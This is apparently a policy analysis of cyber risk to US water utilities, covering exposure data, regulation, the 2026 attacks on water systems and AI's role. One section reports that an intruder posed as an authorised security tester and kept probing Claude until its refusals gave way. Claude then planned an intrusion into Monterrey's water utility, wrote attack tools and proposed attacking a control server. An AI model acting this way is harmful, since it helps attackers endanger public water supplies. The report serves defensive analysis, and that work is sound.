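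None of these numbers measures the share of small utilities that are exposed. Even if each of the 400 displays belonged to a different community system, they would account for less than 1 percent of such systems. But Censys could count only displays that it recognised as belonging to water facilities, and displays are only one kind of control device. On the other hand, one utility may own several exposed devices, and some devices that outsiders can reach are properly protected.

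The success of 2025 may be hard to repeat with other equipment. About 70 percent of the exposed industrial systems that Censys sees worldwide are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records often list the telephone company instead of the equipment's owner. Researchers who find such a device may not know whom to warn. The utility may not know about the connection either if a contractor installed it.

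### What happened when someone offered free training

The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a Microsoft-sponsored pilot that tested whether water utilities would improve their security if help were free. The institute, which trains smaller organisations in security, hoped to engage up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities over two years. It offered them a personal coach and a course on passwords, software updates, deceptive emails and safe file storage. To finish, a utility had to complete the course, write policies and a plan for responding to an attack, and train its employees.

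After the institute telephoned more than 1,000 utilities and spoke at conferences, 72 utilities began the course and 43 finished it. The participants were not all small utilities, as about a third served more than 10,000 people. Completion rates were similar across sizes. The course was meant to take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer. Some reported having very few staff, and in some cases the person taking the course was the utility's only employee.

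In a survey with 57 responses, more than 90 percent agreed that they understood the basics better. When asked what might keep them from acting on the advice, 26 respondents cited a lack of security staff and 24 a lack of money. Only 13 cited a lack of guidance, which is what most free government programmes provide. The respondents had volunteered for a security course, so the typical utility probably has even less time for security. The pilot measured whether people finished a course, but not whether their plants became harder to attack.

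The report's figures don't support its claim that coaching greatly improved completion. It gives completion rates of 76.7 percent with a coach and 23.3 percent without, but 76.7 percent of the 60 coached utilities is 46, and only 43 utilities finished in total. The two percentages add up to 100 and match 33 and 10 of the 43 finishers. If they are shares of finishers, 10 of the 12 utilities without a coach finished, compared with 33 of the 60 with one. Coaching may still help, since utilities that chose to go without it were perhaps more confident to begin with, but this pilot doesn't show that it does.

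### Rules for larger systems, advice for small ones

In 2002 Congress required community systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess how vulnerable they were to deliberate attack and to send the assessment to EPA. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 kept that threshold but required the assessments to cover natural hazards too. Utilities now have to consider the security of their computer systems, among other things, and review their assessments and plans every five years. They no longer send EPA the assessment, only a certification that they have done it.

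The law covers about 9,600 systems, which serve almost 93 percent of community systems' customers. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) says the law leaves out smaller systems because a failure at a larger system would affect more people and larger systems can better afford new technology and specialists. This cut-off is reasonable if the aim is to protect the most people for the least money. But it leaves about 40,000 systems with no federal duty even to consider the problem, and an attacker who targets whatever is reachable won't spare them because they are small.

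EPA tried to go further in March 2023 with a memorandum that told states to evaluate the cybersecurity of OT when they inspect water systems. States already make these inspections every three years or so to look at wells, pumps and treatment. Opponents went to court, arguing that EPA had skipped the required rulemaking procedure and exceeded its powers under the Safe Drinking Water Act. EPA withdrew the memorandum that October. Two senators who want new legislation say that lawsuits by states forced the withdrawal (Water Online, 2026). Kramer and colleagues add that much of the water sector also opposed the memorandum.

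On GAO's recommendation, EPA later reviewed its legal powers. It concluded that small drinking water systems have no duty to assess their cyber risks and that it has very limited authority to change this. EPA can still give advice and, in an emergency, order a utility to fix a dangerous flaw.

### The proposals of 2026

After attackers disrupted water systems in at least seven states in July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*. The bill would have EPA set binding minimum standards for drinking water systems of every size, though the standards could vary with a system's size and level of risk. Inspectors would visit a representative sample of systems each year. EPA would enforce the standards unless a state showed that it had the staff and expertise to take over. According to the *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) from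 Senator Schiff's office, publicly owned utilities would no longer be exempt from reporting cyber incidents.

These inspections could show how common weak defences are among small utilities, which the existing evidence can't. The bill lets inspectors consider risk when choosing systems, so analysts would have to correct for this to get an accurate national rate. It would allow only general, sector-wide results to be made public, which should be enough for this purpose.

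The case for binding standards is that voluntary measures have reached few utilities. Hardly any belong to WaterISAC, and more than 1,000 phone calls filled fewer than half of the places in a free course. The head of the association of private water companies said that its members had long supported national standards, according to a press release from Senator Gallego's office. But Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, writes that Republicans and the industry have long fought standards set in law.

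The dispute is partly about who would write the rules. Several water associations favour an independent body that would set standards under EPA's supervision, as a similar body does for electricity. The Congressional Research Service notes that the comparison is imperfect. Power grids connect whole regions, so one weak company can endanger its neighbours, whereas a failure at a water utility usually stays in one community. The Service also asks whether EPA and the states know enough about cybersecurity to oversee such rules, and warns that a central collection of utilities' weaknesses would attract attackers. The Senate bill is meant to reduce that risk by restricting access to the documents and exempting them from public records laws.

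Utilities' more basic objection is that they lack the money and people to comply. After the July attacks, the American Water Works Association asked congressional leaders for "the support utilities have long needed" (AWWA, 2026). The Senate bill would authorise $300 million a year for drinking water security and the same amount for wastewater. Divided equally among the community systems, the drinking water money would come to about $6,000 each, which might pay for some equipment but not an employee's salary. The bill would give priority to smaller and riskier systems, so some would get much more. However, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, and it never specifically funded the security grants it created in 2018. Grants for systems serving 10,000 people or more did start in 2023.

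The objection that utilities lack the capacity to meet more requirements seems strongest for the smallest systems. If most of the larger utilities that EPA inspected could not produce an adequate plan, a one-person utility is unlikely to manage a longer list of requirements alone. Kramer and colleagues would therefore strengthen the defences of large utilities and give small ones hands-on help. Their approach fits the evidence better than uniform standards or more free guidance.

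Several schemes already offer such help, but most are small or new. The federal government and Texas have started a pilot in which private companies find and fix utilities' weaknesses for free. A bill from 2025 would add cybersecurity to an existing programme that sends travelling technicians, known as circuit riders, to rural water systems. SecurityWeek's *US Water Systems Get Cyber Boost From New Senate Bill* reports that volunteers launched a Water Watch Center for under-resourced utilities at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in August 2026. American University cautions that volunteers can reach only so many utilities and that the smaller ones may need government funds. According to GAO, the administration has requested a cut of about 65 percent for 2027 to the part of CISA's budget that includes technical assistance to utilities and other infrastructure owners.

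### Do weak defences make AI more important?

Several advocates of stronger protection argue that AI makes it urgent. Kramer and colleagues, like Corman, worry about models that can find software flaws, and they point out that the latest models have found thousands of previously unknown ones in major software. It is only partly right to conclude that AI matters most at the utilities with the weakest defences.

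The Hacker News reported Forescout's assessment that attackers could have produced the publicly described effects of July 2026 without exploiting any software flaw, because the controllers were already reachable. At a utility with controllers this exposed, a model that is very good at finding software flaws adds little to an attacker's chance of getting in. It would add more at a utility that has fixed its obvious weaknesses.

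Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all beginners who try can get into an unprotected utility without AI. AI could at most double their success rate. At a well-protected utility, perhaps 1 in 100 gets in without AI and 10 in 100 with it. That is a tenfold increase, but beginners with AI are still only one-fifth as likely to get in there as beginners without AI are at the unprotected utility. Better defences can therefore make AI's effect look larger when it is measured as a multiple, even though they reduce the number of break-ins.

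Weak defences leave AI less to contribute to getting in, but they make any help with understanding the process, which outsiders have mostly lacked, far more dangerous. Suppose AI explains what the equipment does, and this raises an intruder's chance of causing harm from 2 percent to 10 percent. Even if AI gives no help with getting in, a beginner's overall chance of causing harm rises from 1 percent to 5 percent at the unprotected utility and from 0.02 percent to 0.1 percent at the protected one. Both increases are fivefold, but the first adds 50 times as much risk.

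Small staffs may add to the danger, because an operator who looks after several towns could take longer to notice a change. But many small systems are simple enough to run by hand. The inspections and scans can't show which effect is larger. They describe utilities' defences and include no comparison of attackers with and without AI.

### Fixes that help against any attacker

Utilities can choose their first repairs without knowing whether an intruder will use AI. The best first step is to take control devices off the public internet, which puts them out of direct reach of both a skilled person and a beginner with a chatbot. Corman's rule is that a utility shouldn't connect a device it can't afford to protect. But utilities that depend on remote access would then have to pay for a secure connection or for staff to drive to their sites much more often.

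EPA's list of recommended actions also includes changing default passwords, keeping an inventory of equipment, training staff, making backups and practising the response to an attack. American University also advises separating the control network from email and other office systems and keeping a record of remote access. Such a record would have helped the engineers in Maroochy. Many of these measures are free or cheap, as EPA often points out, but the pilot's participants had too few staff to carry them out.

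How well software updates protect a utility depends more on what AI can do. If models shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, a utility that waits months to test an update will be exposed for more of those months. Corman doubts that updates will reach water equipment quickly enough, partly because manufacturers don't always know which third-party software their products contain. This strengthens the case for disconnecting old equipment instead of relying on updates.

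Backups and manual operation limit the damage when everything else has failed. Wright, a witness at the same congressional hearing as Corman, said the water sector had been very successful at running plants by hand. She also warned that utilities are adding automation and remote control, which increases the risk of attack where nobody is in charge of security. Staff in the Utah city ran the system by hand for about three weeks without interrupting the water supply, but the work was tiring and the city needed 18 months to recover fully.

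## The 2026 campaign against American water systems

Over about two days in late July 2026, attackers locked staff out of control equipment at dozens of American water and sewage utilities. In *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), Rob Lee, who heads the industrial security firm Dragos, said he could not recall another time when so many targets at once had suffered real effects on their operations. This campaign is the largest known against water utilities, and nothing public indicates that the attackers used AI.

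### The warnings of April and July

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Slowik, the Dataminr analyst, said that intruders had been getting into American water and energy systems since shortly after the war began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

On 7 April, the FBI, CISA, EPA and three other federal bodies issued a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. They had learned from victims that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs in local government, energy and water since at least March. In a few cases the attacks had interrupted operations and cost the victims money. EPA (2026) said the same day that drinking water and wastewater systems were affected. The agencies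 thought the group was probably reacting to the war. They noted that CyberAv3ngers had carried out similar attacks in 2023, but did not say that it was responsible for those in 2026.

The agencies updated the advisory on 22 July. The group was now attacking controllers from more manufacturers, and some of its changes had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without alerting anyone. At one victim, the intruders had overridden the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. This is more worrying than anything in the Muleshoe video, because someone who overrides a safety limit presumably has some idea of what it does. But the updated advisory doesn't identify the victim as a water utility or mention any resulting damage.

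WaterISAC sent the update to its members that evening and strongly recommended taking controllers off the public internet (WaterISAC, *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)*, 2026). The attacks in Minnesota began four days later. By then, utilities had had almost 16 weeks to act on the April warning, but many evidently had not. The successful clean-up of 2025 had started from a list of specific displays, whereas the 2026 warnings went to everyone. CISA (2026) later pointed out that staff, vendors or contractors had installed some of the connections without documenting them. Some utilities may therefore not have known which devices to disconnect.

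### Minnesota, 26 and 27 July

The attacks in Minnesota took place on a Sunday and a Monday. Minnesota IT Services, the state's technology agency, said they affected more than 30 community water systems. It counted a system as affected if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not customers noticed anything. Most of the confirmed attacks involved equipment for monitoring and controlling the system remotely.

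Of the four cities that described what had happened to them, Braham, which has about 1,700 residents, was probably hit hardest. Staff found early on Monday that the treatment plant had stopped, and the city asked people to use as little water as possible while the tower supplied the town. Nate George, the mayor, said that public works staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes. McLaughlin gave a slightly different account, in which workers took manual control of a pump and had the water flowing again after a couple of hours. City officials reported no physical damage and no effect on water quality, according to WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*.

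Plymouth, a much larger city of about 80,000 people, lost communication with two water towers and several of its sewage pumping stations. Crews ran the system by hand, and the city had restored communications by Tuesday afternoon. It told residents that water levels and quality had not suffered.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attackers affected automated controls in South St. Paul and Maple Plain, but both cities maintained service. Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency to support its response, and officials soon concluded that they had dealt with the immediate threat.

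None of the Minnesota cities told residents to boil their water, according to Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide*.

### Reports from other states

Michigan came next. It received a federal alert on Tuesday 28 July, and local utilities then began to report matching activity. By Saturday the state had counted nine affected systems. A state spokesman said in Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) that all of them had kept operating safely and that local operators had dealt with the problems.

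The Clayton County Water Authority, outside Atlanta, Georgia, discovered in the middle of the night that a pumping station had failed, disrupting water service in parts of the county's north. The authority issued a precautionary boil-water notice and lifted it after testing. It confirmed on 3 August that it was investigating cyber activity, and a neighbouring authority reported an incident the next day. A utility in South Dakota had also reported an incident, according to The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states*.

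On 6 August, Cape May and Woodbine, New Jersey, disclosed attacks. Paganini (2026), in *Iran-Linked Hackers Target More US Water Infrastructure in New Jersey and Alabama*, cites local reports that the attackers hit Cape May's sewer department and Woodbine's water department almost simultaneously, and that the effects lasted about 12 hours. Cape May's city manager said the hackers had changed settings to block remote access but had not used their control of the system for anything else. Water kept running, and tests found nothing wrong with it. In Childersburg, Alabama, the utility disconnected its monitoring and control network after an attack on a PLC, with no reported loss of service.

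The attackers struck in New Jersey and Alabama on 27 July, the same day that Braham's plant stopped. The public heard about Cape May and Woodbine about ten days later. Headlines in August described the attacks as spreading, largely because the reports came out gradually. The timing matters for judging the attackers' methods, because a simultaneous campaign requires preparation, while a gradual one could mean that the group was learning as it went.

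### How much harm the attacks did

Most of the attacks whose effects are public ended with operators locked out, the third of the six outcomes described earlier. The FBI received some reports of more serious effects. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects but does not identify where they occurred. CISA reported the same day that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The harm to a utility depended partly on whether the device controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

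No official has publicly reported an illness or unsafe drinking water. Tests supported this in Clayton County and New Jersey, and Michigan reported no known impacts that raised a public health concern. There is less evidence for the many unnamed utilities. A boil-water notice is a sensible precaution after a loss of pressure, but it burdens residents even if every sample comes back clean.

The limited harm may partly reflect what the attackers wanted. Alex Orleans, an analyst at the email security company Sublime Security, thought Iran was mainly trying to frighten Americans and impress its own leadership. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, also doubted that the attackers had a particular physical objective. If these informed guesses are right, the same people might do more damage in an attack meant to cause it.

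As in 2023, the attackers needed little knowledge of water treatment to lock operators out. At least one case may have been an exception. An organisation told the FBI that it had found altered control programs at several of its sites, which goes beyond changing a password, but the FBI did not describe what the alterations did.

### Seven states, twelve states, 100 systems

The published totals look inconsistent but measure different things on different dates.

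| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Minnesota IT Services | More than 30 | Minnesota water systems with confirmed malicious activity |
| 30 July | FBI and EPA | At least 7 | States where utilities had reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July |
| 1 August | Michigan state officials | 9 | Affected water systems in Michigan |
| 4 August | ABC News, cited by The Record | At least 12 | States where utilities were repairing the effects |
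| 21 August | CISA | More than 100 | Exposed systems targeted during July |

The FBI's figure and the later figure of 12 are compatible, since both are minimums and utilities kept coming forward. The FBI's figure has more authority because it counts reports the bureau received, while the figure of 12 came through the press. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, published a day after ABC's report, attributes it to unnamed sources. Utilities or officials in at least six states have spoken publicly about attacks: Minnesota, Michigan, South Dakota, Georgia, New Jersey and Alabama.

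*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA's figure comes from guidance published on 21 August. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* notes that it was the first public federal estimate of how many systems the attackers had targeted. The figure covers the whole of July, not only the last week. CISA counted "internet-exposed systems", which could equally mean whole utilities or pieces of equipment, and one utility can own several pieces. CISA did not say how many of the targeted systems were disrupted. Even if each one belonged to a different community water system, the attackers would have targeted about 1 in 500 such systems.

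Minnesota's large share needs explaining, because the same equipment is used across the country. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026), Corman said that in theory the problem should appear in all 50 states. A contractor may have set up many of the Minnesota systems in the same way. The FBI and EPA noted such similarities among several victims and warned that they could let attackers repeat a success, but did not name a state. Alternatively, Minnesota may have looked harder and sooner than other states did. Michigan's reports arrived only after the federal alert, and a small utility that had a brief fault and fixed it by hand might never have suspected an attack. The true total could therefore be well above 100.

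### Who was responsible

Officials have been much firmer about who was behind the spring attacks than about who was behind those in late July. In April, six federal bodies publicly attributed the spring attacks to a group affiliated with Iran, and they repeated this in July, joined by the Treasury Department. But the agencies did not name a culprit in either of the alerts they issued on 30 July, after the attacks in Minnesota.

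By 31 July, several US officials had told reporters that intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks, though the agencies had not reached a definitive conclusion. The FBI declined to say whom it suspected. Stengle and Tucker reported that Minnesota's investigators had noticed similarities in the timing and the technology but had not established that one culprit was behind every incident.

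Outside experts were less cautious. Slowik attributed the attacks to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, thought the attacks should be treated as Iranian until proven otherwise. President Trump dismissed the idea that Iran was involved and blamed Minnesota's government, without offering evidence. Governor Tim Walz replied that Trump knew exactly who had done it.

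McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that the government had still not named anyone as responsible for the attacks, although an unnamed expert said there was intelligence linking them to the Revolutionary Guard. No Iranian group had claimed credit, whereas in 2023 CyberAv3ngers put its message on the victims' screens. On 18 August, Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, called the attacks Iranian without qualification and described them as months in the making. Two days later, Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, still wrote of suspected links to Iran. By 27 August, officials had still not formally attributed the attacks, according to Paganini.

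This caution has some basis. The FBI had seen the late-July lockouts only on controller models that the April and July advisories had not listed. The intruders described in those advisories had also tampered with programs and alarms, while most of the late-July victims seem to have suffered a cruder attack. Press accounts often merge the two. Paganini, for example, includes disabled alarms when describing the July incidents. One group may well have done both, since a group with several skills can choose the simplest. But the timing and choice of targets are circumstantial evidence of this, and the government's formal finding covers only the earlier activity.

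### What Unit 42 found

On 30 November, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the most detailed public investigation. It worked with the product security team at Siemens, which makes industrial controllers. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) names CyberAv3ngers as the group behind a sustained campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. It traces the group's shift from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls.

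The group had spent 18 months assembling a changing set of rented servers with commercial engineering software, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of the research. It had rented some of the servers more than two years before the government's warning. The preparations therefore began well before the war, though the war may explain when the group used them.

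The controllers were reachable from the internet, so the attackers did not need to discover a new software flaw. They did not need custom malware either, and Unit 42 thinks they probably used the kind of software engineers use to program the devices. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) adds that tools for another type of industrial equipment appeared on one server every month between March and June 2026.

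These findings can be reconciled with what other experts said in the summer, when Alec Davison, an analyst at WaterISAC, described the tactics as unsophisticated and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos called the targets "very low-hanging fruit". Each break-in was easy, but the long preparation seems to have given the group the means to work with many kinds of equipment. Unit 42 could trace the servers over eighteen months, but that doesn't show how many people worked on the project or how hard they worked. A small team that did little for most of that time would leave similar traces.

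Unit 42's public attribution is stronger than the government's, but it is a private company's judgement about the campaign as a whole. It adds to the evidence that Iran was behind the late-July attacks, but does not establish who was responsible at each utility.

### Did the attackers use AI?

No public evidence shows that the attackers used AI. The two federal alerts of 30 July describe exposed devices and changed passwords, and neither mentions AI. Unit 42's published findings concern rented servers and commercial software. A separate federal advisory of 19 August covers AI-written scripts, but it is not evidence about the July lockouts.

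The lack of evidence that the attackers used AI is only weakly reassuring, because victims would not see most uses of it. A utility can find out that someone changed a password, but not whether that person had asked a chatbot how the controller worked. AI could have helped the attackers learn about unfamiliar equipment or make sense of a victim's control program, and the traces would be on their own computers or in an AI company's records. If they ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use outside its maker's control, no company would have records.

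But the attackers could probably have managed without AI. CyberAv3ngers had already broken into American utilities in 2023, when chatbots were far less capable. Forescout judged that the July attackers needed no software flaw, so little about the attack would have required AI. The near-simultaneous timing didn't require it either, because ordinary programs have long been able to repeat an action across many machines.

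This makes it hard to use the growing number of attacks as evidence that AI has lowered the barrier. Between 2023 and 2026, AI models improved enormously and attacks on water systems became larger, but the United States also went to war with a country whose hackers had already targeted American utilities. The agencies gave the war as the likely reason for the escalation. Attributing part of the increase to AI would require evidence about how the attackers worked, which the number of victims doesn't provide.

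A prepared group attacking exposed controllers can therefore already do a lot without AI, and AI has more room to help it cause deliberate damage than to help it gain access.

The campaign reveals much less about attackers without government backing. If AI let a few volunteers assemble in weeks what CyberAv3ngers apparently took 18 months to build, more groups could attempt attacks on this scale, even if each attack were no more harmful than the ones in July. Experiments with less skilled people could test whether AI can shorten the work that much. If the July attackers worked without AI, no restriction on AI models would have stopped them.

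## Attacks in which investigators found signs of AI use

Nobody has shown that the July attackers used AI, but investigators reported signs of it in three other cases that became public in 2026. An intruder in Mexico used commercial models against a city's water utility. Someone wrote malicious software aimed at Israeli water plants, apparently with a model's help. Unidentified hackers used AI-written scripts against industrial controllers in the United States. Nobody has reported that any of the three disrupted a water supply. The evidence of AI use is much better in the Mexican case than in the other two because the intruder's conversations with a model survive.

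### Monterrey

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found publicly accessible material from an attack, including long conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit concluded that someone had broken into Mexico's federal tax authority, its electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility, and had stolen 150 gigabytes of data. Check Point Research (2026), part of another security company, says the campaign hit nine agencies and ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026.

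The intruder remains unidentified. Gambit's researchers did not think a foreign government was involved. Check Point describes a single operator who wanted money, but this motive is partly a guess because Gambit could not tell what, if anything, the intruder had done with the stolen identities.

Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security firm, to examine the attack on the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program, which it kept revising as parts failed. Another tool went from rudimentary to fully working within two days.

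The intruder entered the utility's office network in January and then told Claude to survey it. It is unclear whether AI helped with the entry. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported Gambit's finding that the intruder had broken into several of the victims manually, but did not name those victims.

During the survey, Claude came across a server that passes data between the control equipment and the office network. The intruder had shown no meaningful knowledge of control systems and had not asked Claude to find any, but Claude recognised what the server was for and rated it a valuable target. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) also pointed out to utilities that nobody had explicitly told the model to look for OT. Dragos reports that Claude identified the server within hours of the intruder gaining access to the office network, and that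 the same work usually takes considerably longer by hand.

Claude then recommended trying to get into the system and made many automated attempts to log in. They all failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had breached the OT. Some online retellings claim that the attacker reached the utility's controllers, which contradicts the findings of Dragos, which examined the files.

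The attempt therefore stopped at the third step of the attack chain, *reach the control equipment*, and provides no evidence about whether Claude could have helped with the later steps. Recognising that a server is related to pumps takes far less knowledge than working out what the pumps should be doing, which is the knowledge outsiders have mostly lacked. The intruder never got far enough to need much specialised knowledge of control systems, so this case can't support a conclusion as broad as that of Ari Ben Am, a fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, who told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need such knowledge.

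Dragos concluded more narrowly that AI made known techniques faster to use and made OT more visible to people already inside an office network. It found no new techniques and no new abilities specific to industrial equipment. The greater visibility of OT may be the more important effect. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, thought that some of the break-ins were opportunistic, because the intruder kept asking Claude where else to find government identities. If that was also true in Monterrey, the intruder was after personal records, and the attempt on the control system began with a suggestion from the model. Without the model, a data thief might never have noticed the server. AI could therefore increase the number of people who try to attack OT, even if it doesn't improve anyone's chance of success.

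It is harder to say how much of the work AI did. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports Gambit's estimate that Claude executed about 75 percent of the remote commands sent to government computers. This figure covers the whole campaign, not only the water utility. It is also a poor measure of how much the intruder depended on AI, because surveying a network can take hundreds of trivial commands, and a person may have made the few important decisions.

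Some claims about AI's role have also become stronger as they were repeated. In February, SC Media reported that Gambit's researchers had evidence that the intruder exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. In another summary, it said that Claude identified all 20.

### Responses from the AI companies and Mexico

Anthropic confirmed the most important part of Gambit's account. It investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts involved. A company representative said the intruder had kept probing Claude until its safeguards failed, although Claude still refused some requests once the campaign was under way.

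In the transcripts, the intruder presented the work as authorised security testing, and Claude objected to instructions to cover up the traces. "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags," it wrote. The intruder changed approach and eventually got the help. The refusals may have slowed the intruder, but they did not prevent a campaign against nine agencies. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6, one of its newest models at the time, had additional detectors that could disrupt misuse.

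OpenAI said it had identified the intruder's attempts to break its rules, its tools had refused to comply, and it had banned the accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings. According to Gambit, ChatGPT advised the intruder on how to move through networks and how likely the victims were to detect the operation, and Dragos describes GPT models analysing the collected data. Perhaps OpenAI was referring only to requests that its systems had recognised as violations. They may have missed others, because sorting stolen records and summarising them in Spanish can look much like ordinary office work.

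Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breaches, the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its networks, and Monterrey's water utility did not immediately comment. Anthropic's response makes it very likely that someone used Claude in this way, but it doesn't establish what happened at each agency. Claims of success in a transcript could be wrong, whether the intruder or the model wrote them. Dragos' analysis supports the claim that the intruder got into the utility's office network, but Dragos was assisting Gambit's investigation, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

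### ZionSiphon

On 16 April 2026 the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware containing functions meant to tamper with chlorine and pressure at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Its code included political messages, one of them in support of Iran, Palestine and Yemen.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the malware first turned up on 29 June 2025, five days after a war between Israel and Iran ended. If a model helped to write it, that model was more than nine months old when Darktrace published its findings, and much weaker than the models available in late 2026.

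Dragos had examined the same sample for its customers in March. In Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, the malware analyst Jimmy Wylie called it "a poor attempt at generating OT malware using an LLM" (a large language model, the technology behind chatbots). He concluded that the malware posed no credible threat to desalination plants or any other critical infrastructure.

The main reason was that the authors seemed to know almost nothing about desalination or about how industrial equipment communicates. The malware was supposed to check whether it had reached a desalination plant, but the software it looked for was fictional. The functions meant to alter chlorine levels also depended on invented details. Wylie found mistakes even in routine parts of the program that had nothing to do with water, and estimated that the authors were easily months of work away from a usable weapon. Wylie sensibly left out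 the technical details to avoid helping anyone repair the malware, so readers have to take part of the analysis on trust.

Wylie's evidence of AI use is the malware's invented details, which he thought were probably a model's guesses. This is reasonable, because models often make up something plausible when asked about things they don't know. But a person who had never seen the inside of a plant might also make up names. Suppose, to use hypothetical numbers, that such details appear in 60 percent of bad malware written with AI and 20 percent of bad malware written without it. An analyst who initially thought the two equally likely should then be only 75 percent confident that AI was used.

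DomainTools, a third security company, was more cautious than Dragos. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* says the code's structure is consistent with some help from a model but "not determinative", and suggests that people directed the overall assembly. It also raises the possibility that the malware was partly a psychological operation, because the threatening messages didn't depend on the program working. The program was broken but still made international news, which would have helped the attackers if they wanted to frighten people.

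Darktrace and Dragos disagreed more about the malware's significance than about the malware itself. Like Dragos, Darktrace noticed that the sample did not work. SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* reported that Darktrace considered the malware unfinished and unlikely to have a real-world impact. *ZionSiphon* (Sivesind, 2026) reported that Darktrace thought it might be a development build. But the company also saw it as a sign of growing experimentation and thought that attacks on OT were coming within reach of smaller groups.

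Wylie thought this kind of coverage did harm. CyberScoop's *Dragos*, a news article on the dispute, reports that he dismissed the malware as "hype" and worried that water utilities would spend their limited time on it instead of on Volt Typhoon, which has actually broken into American infrastructure. Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known pieces of malware that can threaten industrial control systems.

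Dragos has the better case on the sample itself. No one in the dispute seems to have argued that the sample could have hurt anybody. But one failed program is weak evidence against Darktrace's broader claim, because experiments usually fail at first. Dragos' analysts regularly find attack tools for OT, some of them AI-generated, and many don't work. The number of such tools over time and the share that work would be better evidence of the trend than any single sample, but Dragos gave neither figure.

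If AI did supply the invented details, ZionSiphon is an example of a model failing at *understand the process*, the step where attackers most need help. Someone who knew nothing about desalination could get a program that looked like a weapon and have no easy way to tell that it wouldn't work as one. AI may even hold such an attacker back by leading them to spend months on something useless. It would be unwise to count on this, since the sample can't show how often newer models make the same kind of mistake.

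### The federal advisory of 19 August

About three weeks after the July lockouts, five US agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) that hackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers. The warning carries more official weight than Dragos' or Darktrace's findings because the NSA, the main US electronic intelligence agency, helped write it, but it is the hardest of the three cases to check.

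The agencies wrote that the hackers were studying controllers at American sites and developing tools to attack them. The scripts drew on public information and known weaknesses, and the hackers disguised them as legitimate monitoring software. Water was among the six sectors they targeted most, along with energy, chemicals, food and agriculture, manufacturing and commercial facilities.

The agencies said the hackers were reading data from controllers and writing data to them. This goes further than the attempt in Monterrey, because someone who can write to a controller has reached the control equipment and may be able to change what it does. The agencies thought the hackers were probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. They listed damage that could follow but did not report any. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure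 Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes mostly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

The agencies wrote that using AI to generate such scripts was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working attack tools for industrial equipment, but they gave no measurements of either. They also did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They may have recovered the hackers' files, obtained an AI company's records or judged by the style of the code, and these would justify very different degrees of confidence. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons not to reveal how they know something, but outsiders then can't tell how strong the evidence is.

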